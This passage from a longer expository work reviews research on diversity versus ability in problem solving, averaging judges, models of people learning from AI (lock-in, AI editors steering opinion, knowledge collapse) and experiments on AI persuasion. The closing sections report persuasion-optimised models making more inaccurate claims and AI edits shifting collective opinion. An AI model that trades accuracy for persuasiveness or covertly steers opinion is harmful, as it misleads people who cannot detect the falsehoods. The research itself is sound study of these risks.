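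Their computer simulation places 2,000 positions round a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a short program with a list of three different step lengths, each from 1 to 12. A solver with the list (2, 5, 9) that starts at position 40 checks positions 42, 45 and 49 in turn, moves when it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. The solvers in a team take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until none of them can find a higher value.

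There are 1,320 possible solvers. Averaged over 50 trials, the ten best scored 92.56 as a team and ten random ones scored 94.53. The best solvers tended to have similar lists, so they got stuck in the same places. The gap was smaller for teams of twenty, which scored 93.78 and 94.72. When Hong and Page allowed steps of up to 20, which gives 6,840 possible solvers, the ten best scored 93.52 and ten random ones 96.08. However, the solvers didn't differ much in ability, so choosing at random lowered the average individual ability only slightly. In one typical run with the shorter steps, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

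The theorem itself makes these assumptions about a finite pool of solvers:

- No solver ever ends up with a worse solution than it started with, and restarting a solver where it stopped changes nothing.
- Difficulty: no solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Diversity: for every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool moves away from it.
- Uniqueness: a single solver has the highest average score.

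A team can also get stuck only where every member would. Hong and Page draw solvers from the pool at random, with repeats allowed. They conclude that, with probability one, there are team sizes at which a random team beats an equally large team of the best solvers from a larger draw. A large enough random team will contain every kind of solver, so it always reaches the best solution. If the larger draw is big enough, the team of the best consists entirely of copies of the top solver, which together do no better than one copy and so sometimes fail.

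### Thompson's critique and the replies

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, first shows that the theorem is false as stated. Her counterexample has four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. The first solver moves from a to d but stays at b and c. The second moves to c from a or b, and the third moves to b from a or c. At every solution except d, at least one solver moves to another, as the diversity assumption requires, but a team that reaches b or c goes back and forth between them. All three together do no better than the first solver alone.

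This mistake is easy to repair by assuming that no two solutions have the same value. Thompson's more serious complaint is that the repaired theorem is trivial, because its assumptions already imply that the whole pool always succeeds and that the best solver sometimes fails. She illustrates the proof with a die that has a different solver on each face. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce all six solvers. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly produce the best solver at least fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of it. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring.

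Hong and Page had said in the original paper that the identical copies result from using a finite pool, and that in a more general version the best solvers are merely similar. This disclosure answers the charge of concealment better than the charge of irrelevance, because real applicants with equally high scores may think quite differently.

Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result as Hong and Page, but she denies that the theorem explains it. There is about a 1% chance that the highest position lies within 20 steps ahead of the second highest. Otherwise, every solver gets stuck at the second highest, which violates the theorem's diversity assumption. Thompson also built teams with the greatest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. If diversity had caused the random teams' success, we would expect the most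 diverse teams to do best. Thompson attributes their success to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends the theorem, calling Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity. It also says she doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, but finds considerable value in her point about randomness. The counterexample is correct, though, as anyone can check by hand. The defence is more persuasive against the charge that the theorem is trivial. Every theorem's conclusion is in some sense contained in its assumptions, and a simple theorem can still draw attention to something people overlook, in this case that people who score highest on one test may all have the same blind spot.

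Evidence about when diversity beats ability has to come from elsewhere. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and found them inadequate for studying the trade-off between the two, though it allowed that diversity may sometimes beat ability. One difficulty is that the models use random values, so neighbouring positions are unrelated and a solver that does well on one circle has no skill that would carry over to another. In later simulations with smoother landscapes, where good solutions lie near other good ones, teams of the best solvers did better than diverse teams, but diverse teams regained the advantage when the pool of possible methods was larger. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that studies of numerical estimation had found diversity more important than individual ability, while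 ability tended to be more important for hard technical or mathematical problems.

Geller and Misiurewicz (2023), in *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, built a simpler model that avoids the clones. In this model, a problem is harder when fewer of the possible skills would help solve it. Suppose there are twenty possible skills and two pairs of people. The abler pair share the same two skills, and each person has a 70% chance of using a helpful skill successfully. The varied pair have four different skills between them, but only a 50% chance with each. If just one of the twenty skills would help, the varied pair succeeds 10% of the time and the abler pair 9.1%. If all twenty would help, the abler pair succeeds 99.2% of the time and the varied pair 93.8%. Increasing either ability or diversity helps if the other stays fixed, and diversity is worth relatively more on harder problems.

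The clone objection is weaker when the problem solvers are AI systems, because a developer can run fifty copies of the best one. The copies may give somewhat different answers if the program samples its words at random, but they have the same gaps in what they learned. A mixed team could do better if, for every wrong answer, at least one member would improve on it. Models trained on mostly the same text might not meet that condition.

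Hong and Page also assume that every solver can tell which of two solutions is better. That requires a lot of judgement from each member of a team whose success is supposed to show that ability matters less. The assumption is realistic for computer code that has to pass a test or a proof that a program can check, but not for a question about a drug's long-term effects, where a relay of chatbots could replace a true answer with a more convincing false one. The theorem supports breadth in proposing answers, but it assumes the judgement needed to choose between them.

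### Averaging a few good judges

People can often average the estimates of a few judges who seem knowledgeable instead of relying on one expert or on everybody. In *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested this method with simulations and 90 existing data sets, and found that crowds of five such judges were very accurate across a wide range of settings. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, presents the method as an option when you can rank the people whose opinions you have.

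The formula for correlated errors suggests why so few are enough. Suppose ordinary judges have an error variance of 100, the five best have 30, and the correlation r between any two judges' errors is 0.1. The average of a hundred ordinary judges' estimates then has an error variance of 10.9, compared with 30 for one of the best judges alone and 8.4 for the average of the five best. If r is 0.05, the variance is 7.2 for the five best and about 6 for the hundred ordinary judges, so the larger crowd is slightly more accurate.

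Averaging a small crowd of top-ranked judges also reduces the harm from choosing badly. An excellent short record may be luck, as Trevize's could have been. If the ranking is worthless and all the judges are ordinary, relying on the top judge gives an error variance of 100, while averaging the top five gives 28.

Ranking works better with longer records. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* used data from fantasy soccer, in which millions of people pick players from the English Premier League and score points based on how those players perform in real matches. Smaller crowds chosen in advance beat the larger crowd, and many participants would have done better by imitating someone with a good past record. Fantasy soccer is an unusually favourable case because everyone repeatedly answers the same kind of question and soon learns the result, whereas few sources on the web have a record like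 that.

### Applying the mathematics to AI systems

The mathematics does not show that breadth is generally better than judgement. For equally weighted sources without a common bias, the minimum error variance is the correlation between their errors multiplied by the error variance of a single source. Adding more sources of the same kind can't reduce the variance below that minimum, but a system can do so by weighting its sources better, finding some with different errors, or correcting the error they share. To find out how close a particular AI system is to the minimum, researchers would have to measure several things on questions with known answers.

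They need to know how accurate the sources themselves are on each subject, and how often the available writing misleads most of the people who rely on it. A test of textbook questions will underestimate how often that happens, because textbooks mostly cover matters on which the evidence has turned out to be good. Questions about future events, like those in forecasting contests, are a better test.

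When comparing AI systems, what matters is how correlated their errors are, which is easy to confuse with how often they agree. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions and are both wrong on 1%, so a shared answer is wrong about 1.2% of the time. If they are instead both wrong on 5% of questions, their errors have a correlation of 0.44. Agreement rises only to 90%, but a shared answer is now wrong 5.6% of the time. Researchers can measure this correlation by giving several models the same test and comparing their mistakes.

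Nobody can count the sources behind a single model's answer, so the formula doesn't apply directly. An experiment is easier with a program that retrieves pages and averages their estimates. Suppose researchers select the pages at random from a large set, and the mean squared error is 28 with five pages and 19 with ten. The part of the error that averaging can reduce is then 90/n, where n is the number of pages, and the remaining 10 stays however many pages the program reads. Even a thousand pages would reduce the error only to about 10.1. If the pages have no common bias, the correlation between their errors is 0.1. If they do, the 10 includes that bias too, and the remedy is still better pages or better judgement about them.

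Researchers could then let the program choose its own weights for the same pages. If its error falls well below 10, the program is doing something no equal average of those pages could do, such as detecting a flaw that most of them share. If the error stays at 10 or above, the program may be no better at judging its sources than a rule that weights them equally.

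## Models of people learning from an AI that learns from them

Mathematical models of crowds assume that people form their opinions before anyone pools them. But many people now consult a chatbot before they write, and developers train later versions on some of what those people write. Researchers can't compare the same society with and without chatbots, so they study this feedback loop with mathematical models. Changing one assumption about people or AI systems can reverse the results.

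### How quickly the AI follows its users

In 1974, the American statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple way for people to influence one another. Each person repeatedly replaces her belief with a weighted average of her own belief and other people's. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI system to this model. Everyone starts with one private piece of evidence, and nobody ever receives any more. People first talk to one another once, while the AI trains on their original beliefs. From then on, both follow these rules:

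new belief = (1 − reliance) × average of the beliefs she listens to + reliance × AI's output

new output = ρ × AI's old output + (1 − ρ) × average of people's beliefs

The number ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, sets how much of its old output the AI keeps, so the AI updates quickly when ρ is low. The average in the second line uses training weights, which represent each person's or group's share of the training data.

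Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, estimate how many out of 100 patients a pill will make dizzy. Ana's patients suggest 12 and Ben's suggest 8. Their evidence is equally good, so the best estimate is 10. Ana gives her own view a weight of 80% and Ben's 20%, while Ben gives Ana's view 40% and his own 60%. After one conversation, Ana's estimate is 11.2 and Ben's is 9.6. If they keep talking and weighting views this way, they both end up at 10.67. Ana's evidence gets two-thirds of the final weight because Ben gives her view twice as much weight as she gives his.

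If both doctors rely on an AI for half of each new belief, and the AI gives them equal training weights, they settle on about 10.32 with fast updating (ρ = 0.1) and about 10.08 with slow updating (ρ = 0.9). Both are better than 10.67, and slow updating comes very close to the ideal.

The AI's first output is 10, because it trains on the original estimates, before Ana has influenced Ben. With these numbers, the final belief is a weighted average of that 10 and 10.5, which reflects what the doctors believe once they have talked. The first output gets 83% of the weight when the AI updates slowly but only 36% when it updates fast, because a fast AI soon retrains on opinions that Ana has already shaped. It then passes them back to both doctors as if they were fresh evidence, which is another case of double counting, spread over time.

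But slow updating also preserves the effects of bad training. If Ana wrote 90% of the training text, the AI's first output would be 11.6. The doctors would then settle on 11.15 with fast updating and 11.48 with slow updating. In both cases, they would have done better without the AI.

Developers don't know exactly who listens to whom, so they can't tailor training weights to a particular society. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any choice of weights is safe across many possible societies. They divide people into a majority and a minority, with members of each group talking mostly to each other. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, and two people in the same group are ten times as likely to be linked as two people in different groups, then without AI the majority's evidence gets 78% of the final weight, compared with its fair share of 67%.

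They then look for training weights that would improve on this at every level of segregation within a range, however much each group relies on the AI. They prove that a range of training weights does so when ρ is above a threshold, and that essentially none do when it is below. The threshold is at least one half, so the AI has to keep at least half of its old output at each step.

Differences in how much people rely on the AI help to explain this. People who rely on it less change their minds less, so their evidence gains influence. If Ana relies on the AI for 10% of each new belief and Ben for 90%, they settle on 10.49 when the AI updates quickly and 10.15 when it updates slowly. If they swap percentages, they settle on 10.23 and 10.06. Not knowing which doctor relies more on the AI therefore matters about three times as much when the AI updates quickly.

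The theorem shows only that no single choice of training weights is safe in every case, including a society where the majority relies on the AI for nearly everything and the minority almost ignores it. This is a very demanding test, and an AI can fail it without doing harm. For example, a fast AI with equal training weights helped Ana and Ben under all three patterns of reliance. The theorem also assumes that the range includes highly segregated societies. If the majority is twice the minority's size, the range must include societies where links within a group are more than 40 times as likely as links between groups, though Acemoglu and colleagues say they chose such bounds to simplify the analysis.

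They also show that if that same majority supplied more than 80% of the training weight, and both groups relied equally on the AI, learning would always be worse than without it, and the harm would grow with segregation. If the AI instead gives the majority less than half the weight and people rely on it only a little, it helps at moderate levels of segregation. But it overcorrects when segregation is low, and when segregation is high, the groups talk too rarely to correct the AI's tilt towards the minority.

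The case for slow updating depends heavily on the assumption that no new evidence arrives, so an old output can't be out of date. Suppose a better drug trial showed that 15 in a hundred patients get dizzy, and everyone immediately believed it. An AI that had been saying 10 would reach 14.5 after one update if ρ were 0.1. If ρ were 0.9, it would still be saying about 12 after five updates. Where knowledge changes quickly, a developer would have to weigh this delay against the protection from double counting.

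### One AI for every subject, or one for each

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with local ones that each cover one subject. Suppose Ana has evidence about the pill and Ben has evidence about the town's water. In the model, the informed person's starting belief on each subject is 1 and the uninformed person's is 0, so ideally both would end at 1 on both subjects. The local AI for the pill trains only on Ana's beliefs about it, and the one for the water trains only on Ben's. On each subject, the informed person also relies on the local AI more than the uninformed person does.

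The table shows how far the final beliefs are from 1, with fast updating throughout. Ana and Ben listen to each other as before. The global AI gives them equal training weights, and both rely on it for 50% of each new belief. With local AIs, the informed person relies on AI for 50% of each new belief and the other person relies on it for 30%.

| | Error about the pill | Error about the water | Sum |
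|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| One global AI | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Two local AIs | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Two of the sums are exactly 1 because a global AI uses the same training weights for every subject. Ana's share of the influence is therefore the same for the pill as for the water. If her share is 58%, beliefs about the pill reach only 0.58, an error of 0.42. Ben has the remaining 42%, so beliefs about the water reach only 0.42, an error of 0.58. Changing the training weights moves error from one subject to the other without reducing the total. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local AIs always bring the total below 1, so a global AI that replaces them must do worse on at least one subject.

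The case this makes for small specialised systems over large general ones depends on how the model treats ignorance. Ben knows nothing about the pill, but Ana averages his 0 into her belief as if it were evidence. A real person in Ben's position would be more likely to admit not knowing, or to ask a doctor. The model also uses one fixed set of training weights for all subjects. A real language model learns about sourdough mostly from people who write about sourdough, so a single large model may behave like many local ones. The local AIs do well here because the equations specify whose evidence is relevant. A general system could have the same advantage in judging sources.

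### Confidence that multiplies

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents a model in which a false belief can become permanent even though people get new evidence in every round. Each person repeatedly measures the same unknown quantity, with random errors. She keeps a private estimate, which is the average of her own measurements, and an overall belief, which combines this estimate with the AI's view. The AI forms its view from everyone's overall beliefs. Neither the people nor the AI correct for their own influence on the other's beliefs.

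Each side also discounts the other. A trust value of 0.2 means that it counts the other's stated evidence at a fifth of face value. If N is the number of people plus one AI, Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in occurs when

(N − 1) × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

Suppose a hundred people consult one AI and both trust values are 0.2, so the product of the number of people and the two trust values is 4. Each person starts with one measurement. The AI adds up the hundred reports at a fifth of their value, which gives 20 measurements' worth of evidence. Each person then counts a fifth of that, or 4 measurements' worth. The next two round trips raise this to 16 and then 64, although nobody has measured anything new.

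At first this is mostly legitimate, because the AI is passing on other people's evidence. But the group made only a hundred measurements in the first round, and by the fourth round trip the echoes of that round count for more than a hundred. After ten round trips, each person has made about 20 measurements of her own, while the echo of the first round counts for about a million. Above the threshold, private evidence can never catch up, because it grows by the same amount each round while the echo is multiplied.

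Below the threshold, each echo of a measurement is weaker than the last. If both trust values are 0.05, the product is 0.25, and the original measurement counts as 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + ..., or about 1.33. People become somewhat overconfident, but new measurements still lead them to the truth. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations at each of several values of the product. At 0.9, beliefs approached the truth, and at 1.1 they settled on a false value every time.

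The theorem as printed has the wrong quantity. It states that the private estimate fails to reach the truth, but that estimate averages more and more unbiased measurements, so it approaches the truth whatever the AI does. The proof in the appendix is about the overall belief, and the theorem makes sense if it refers to that instead.

"False" here also means only that a belief isn't exactly right. In the example where trust values are 0.2 and the AI makes no measurements itself, the final belief depends mostly on the first three rounds, or roughly 300 measurements. If a single measurement is typically off by 10, the group will end up about 0.6 from the truth. That would be an excellent estimate for most purposes, but people would be far too confident in it.

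Lock-in would do much more damage if the early evidence shared a flaw or if the truth later changed. If a bad drug trial misled everyone in the first few rounds, no number of later good trials would outweigh the repetition of its result. Qiu and colleagues' equations exclude both possibilities because they assume that measurement errors are independent and the truth is fixed. The theorem therefore shows that beliefs can become immovable, but concluding that they will be badly wrong requires a further assumption about the early evidence.

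In the formula, the trust needed for lock-in also falls as the group grows. With 101 members, including the AI, both trust values need only exceed 0.1. With ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the threshold would be about 0.00003. Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding that lock-in is almost inevitable for a popular chatbot, since people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They suggest that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

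The size of the group would also cancel out if the AI averaged its users' stated evidence instead of adding it up, because its trust in each person would then be 1/(N − 1). Lock-in would then require people to count the AI's stated evidence at more than face value. The threshold would be the same for an AI that served only one person and took her evidence at face value. Qiu and colleagues point out that personalised systems can still produce lock-in, in a small echo chamber for each user, but by their formula this takes far more trust than when a hundred people share one system.

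Qiu and colleagues extend the proof to people whose trust in the AI differs and slowly changes, as long as the sum of the products of trust stays above 1 by a fixed margin. The proof also assumes that nobody ever becomes suspicious, which is harder to accept. Someone who had measured something 20 times would have to keep believing an AI that claimed a million measurements' worth of evidence, even if her own results kept contradicting it. Some people would probably question where the AI's evidence came from.

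### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also tried the idea with language models instead of equations. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to play both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read the group's views and stated its own, and then each simulated person updated their view. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated every view on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

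Opinions became much less varied on all four topics. In the Ginsburg run, views started in two clusters, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic, and Qiu and colleagues report that this held across eight runs.

The prompt's instructions may explain some of this. Each simulated person was told that the authority had expertise, and was instructed to take an unambiguous stance in under ten words and not to call the issue complex. People who aren't allowed to give a moderate answer are likely to end up at an extreme. The simulated people were also very easy to persuade. In one published exchange, a simulated person with "slightly elevated" trust first thought that pride had cost Ginsburg her legacy. After one sentence from the authority, she concluded that resilience had justified Ginsburg's decision to stay.

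The simulated people were a hundred copies of one model, GPT-4.1 nano, with the same training and perhaps the same leanings, so their views may have converged partly because the model favors one side. The topics are also matters of opinion, so the runs can show that views converge but not that they converge on something false. The simulation never introduced new evidence, so it didn't test whether the views would resist it, as locked-in beliefs are supposed to. Qiu and colleagues list this among the improvements they want. Their separate analysis of real ChatGPT conversations gave mixed results.

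### An editor that works like an invisible neighbour

A chatbot can influence a society even if its developer never retrains it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, study an AI that edits what people write to one another, as when a social network offers to improve a post. They build on a model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen in which people never entirely give up the opinion they started with. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and in each round:

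new opinion = stubbornness × starting opinion + (1 − stubbornness) × average of neighbours' edited opinions

edited opinion = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × AI's neutral point

The neutral point is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. The AI pulls every other opinion towards this point, and pulls more strongly when m is smaller.

Suppose everyone in a town starts at 0.4, mildly against a plan to close the high street to cars. The AI's neutral point is 0.8, m is 0.9 and stubbornness is 0.2. One edit moves a post from 0.4 to 0.44, a shift few readers would notice. People read their neighbours' edited posts and move to 0.432. They then write new posts, which the AI also edits, and the town moves to 0.455 in the next round. Opinion eventually settles at about 0.514, very slightly in favour of the plan. The total shift of 0.114 is nearly three times the effect of one edit.

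Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" that talks to everybody and never changes its mind. In the example, the town's final opinion is a weighted average of its starting opinion, 0.4, and the AI's neutral point, 0.8, with weights of 71% and 29%. The AI therefore has well over a tenth of the influence, even though its edits move each post only a tenth of the way towards its neutral point. It can't push the town's opinion past 0.8, however long the process runs.

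For a town where everyone is equally stubborn and each person gives and receives the same total influence, Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the long-run shift in average opinion equals the shift from one edit multiplied by

(1 − stubbornness) / (stubbornness + (1 − stubbornness)(1 − m))

In the example this is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9. The long-run shift depends heavily on stubbornness. It would be 0.19 if stubbornness were 0.1, and 0.036, which is less than the effect of one edit, if stubbornness were 0.5. With m at 0.9, the network amplifies the editor's bias only when stubbornness is below about 0.47.

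Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on part of the real Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. Their tests had found that AI edits tend to push opinions in one direction, so they replaced the straight-line formula with curves based on how Gemma 3, an openly available Google model, had edited real posts. They varied the share of users who let the AI edit their posts. In a population that leaned against abortion, average opinion stayed there without AI and became more favourable to abortion as more users adopted it. The AI's influence was greatest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. When 60% of users adopted it, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit.

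These simulations use real connections and real editing patterns, but they still model people with equations. Tsirtsis and colleagues drew each user's starting opinion and stubbornness at random from distributions they chose. They also assumed that adopters accept every edit and that readers take the edited text as the writer's sincere opinion. In practice, a writer might reject an edit that changed her meaning, and readers who noticed that every post now sounded equally enthusiastic might discount the enthusiasm. If readers took 0.44 to mean 0.4, the bias would disappear from the model.

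Measuring the two kinds of resistance would require different data. A platform could count how often writers accept edits and compare their drafts with the published posts. Researchers would have to ask readers what they think the writer believes to find out whether they allow for the AI's edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform, partly for this reason. LinkedIn's tool for improving posts was a prominent example of such an editor, but the company has since withdrawn it.

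### Rare ideas and retrained models

These models follow a single number, such as the share of patients who get dizzy, but a society can also lose knowledge when fewer people come across unusual ideas, even if its average opinion is right. Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025) models this loss. People can pay the full cost of searching everything that is known, or get a cheaper AI answer that leaves out the rarest ideas. Public knowledge depends on what people have recently found. In the main case, a 20% discount on AI answers leaves public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as they would be without it.

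Suppose one full search in ten turns up a rare idea and AI answers never do. If 100 people search fully, about ten find a rare idea. If 80 of them switch to the AI, only about two do. Each of the 80 may have made a sensible choice, since a full search usually finds nothing unusual. But everyone else loses the chance to hear about what they would have found, and a rare idea, such as an unexpected side effect, can matter to a lot of people.

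Peterson assumes that AI answers leave out rare ideas. That was a reasonable guess about a chatbot that always gives the most common answer, but a research tool that reads hundreds of pages could find obscure work that a tired person would miss. By the same reasoning, if AI made full searches easier, more people would find rare ideas. The model's main result therefore depends on whether AI systems leave out rare ideas, which researchers can measure and which may change from one year's products to the next.

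Training a model on its own output can also narrow it. Researchers call the resulting decline in quality model collapse. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether having several different models slows this down. They divided a fixed body of text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then wrote new text. Hodel and West pooled this text, divided it equally among the copies, and retrained them on it, for ten rounds in all.

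They measured how well the models predicted a separate sample of the original text, using a score called perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. A single model trained on all the text did best at first but quickly got worse. The 16 models started badly, because each was trained on only a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best.

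The best number of models rose as the rounds went on, and it was still rising when Hodel and West extended one experiment to 20 rounds. With a larger model, the best number they tried rose from 4 to 16 over ten rounds. They also tried replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with original text in each round, which is closer to what developers do. This helped the single model most but didn't change the overall pattern.

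Hodel and West's explanation is that a model gains little from text it could have written itself, while text from a different model may contain something it lacks. This fits the mathematics of correlated errors, where a source with different mistakes is more useful than another copy of the same source. But dividing the text also means that each model trains on less machine-written material, which is an advantage in itself once that material has become bad enough. Hodel and West accept that both effects contribute, and their further tests suggest that the amount of text can't fully explain the result.

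This result and the case for local AIs have quite different explanations, although Hodel and West do suggest subsidising specialised systems. Local AIs help Ana and Ben because each one trains on the person who has the evidence. Hodel and West divided their text at random, so none of their models specialised in anything, and any gain from diversity came from the models having different gaps.

Their models were also tiny by current standards, with 124 to 355 million parameters. Nobody read the machine-written text, rejected the poor parts or replied to it, as people do with AI writing on the web. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, not whether its claims are true, so a model could get better at predicting encyclopedia articles and still give the wrong answer about a sleeping pill.

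### If people stopped using the AI

Suppose an AI has helped lead a society to a mistaken belief, and everyone then stops using the AI. The three models of opinion predict different outcomes.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, once Ana and Ben have both settled on 10.32, they stay there, because averaging their beliefs gives 10.32 again and they have kept no separate record of what their patients told them.

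Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their model it lasts only as long as people trust the AI. Each person keeps measuring and retains her private estimate. If her trust in the AI fell to zero, its echo of people's beliefs would drop out of the next calculation, and her overall belief would equal the average of her own measurements. After a long run, that average would be very close to the truth.

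In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, people would drift back toward their original opinions if the editor were removed. The town in the example has moved 0.114 from where it started, and the remaining distance would shrink by a fifth each round, leaving about 0.012 after ten rounds. No one has established how long a round lasts, so ten rounds could mean ten days of posting or several years.

The models give different answers because they let people keep different things: only their current belief, a growing record of their own evidence, or the opinion they started with. The researchers made these choices to keep the mathematics manageable and to study other questions, so whether the models agree is weak evidence about how long an AI's influence would last. An experimenter could learn more by letting people consult a chatbot for several rounds, taking it away, and asking them again later what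 they believe. How long the influence lasts may also vary from person to person. A doctor who has kept her own case notes on the sleeping pill can return to them, but a patient who has only heard about it from a chatbot has no earlier evidence to consult.

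## Experiments on people who consult or argue with AI

The results of the mathematical models of opinion depend heavily on how much an AI changes its users' opinions and how long the change lasts. Researchers can measure both by asking people what they think, letting them talk to a chatbot, and asking again. If researchers randomly assign people to talk to the chatbot or do something else, any average difference between the groups afterwards should come from that assignment. Most of these experiments cover one short conversation.

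### AI against human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report the contests with debating champions and canvassers mentioned earlier. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

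The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people, relative to the comparison group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI's advantage held on every issue. Among people who at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

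Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They returned with 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only 1 point more persuasive, which may be chance. AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is larger than the lead in the table because this analysis estimates AI's effect separately in each experiment.)

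The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

Per message, AI was no more persuasive than a coached champion. This fits McKenna's view that the danger lies in the quantity of argument AI can produce, although McKenna had a whole society in mind, not one chat. It also means the size of AI's lead depends on the setting, since typed conversation suits a machine that writes instantly. The researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, and the humans couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A canvasser who could paste in prepared answers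 might have done better. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so the results don't show that AI would be more persuasive than a trusted friend or a family doctor.

### Why more claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. They conclude that AI's advantage comes largely from the volume of information it delivers.

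Thirteen averages is a small sample, and slowing the AI changed several things at once. A reader who gets 300 words in a second may have less time to think of an objection than one who waits a minute and a half for 50. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possibility, but point out that opinions people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, and the effects of the AI conversations faded no faster than those of the human ones.

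Participants also influence what the AI tells them. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment lets researchers measure the effect of being assigned to a conversation, but they need further assumptions to measure the effect of what the partners said in it. A curious person may ask more questions, receive more facts, and be more willing to change their mind whatever the facts are. Researchers who compared individual conversations would wrongly attribute some of the effect of that willingness to the facts.

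An earlier study offers stronger evidence, because it randomised the AI's instructions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points. Some techniques psychologists have recommended, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

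Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point. Most of the persuasion in this study came from arguments that worked on many kinds of people, rather than from the tailoring to each voter that people have worried a great deal about. The format made a bigger difference. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people about 3 points more.

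### What happens to accuracy

In the levers study, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the instructions and training that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, so more persuasive AI might not leave people better informed, even if facts are what persuade them.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate. Otherwise it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. If it made 25 claims in the first case and 10 in the second, the listener would hear about 16 accurate and 9 inaccurate claims instead of 8 and 2.

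Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most. At each turn, a language model wrote at least twelve replies, and the second model picked one. In the openly available models they tested, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, even though nobody had told the models to lie. The result is a small-scale version of what Deller expects of super-persuasive AI.

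The false claims may be a by-product of saying so much, rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the instruction changed the model's accuracy so little.

Listeners weren't filtering out the falsehoods. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's feeling that the persuader had lied. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The accuracy of persuasive AI will therefore depend mainly on the people who build and instruct it.

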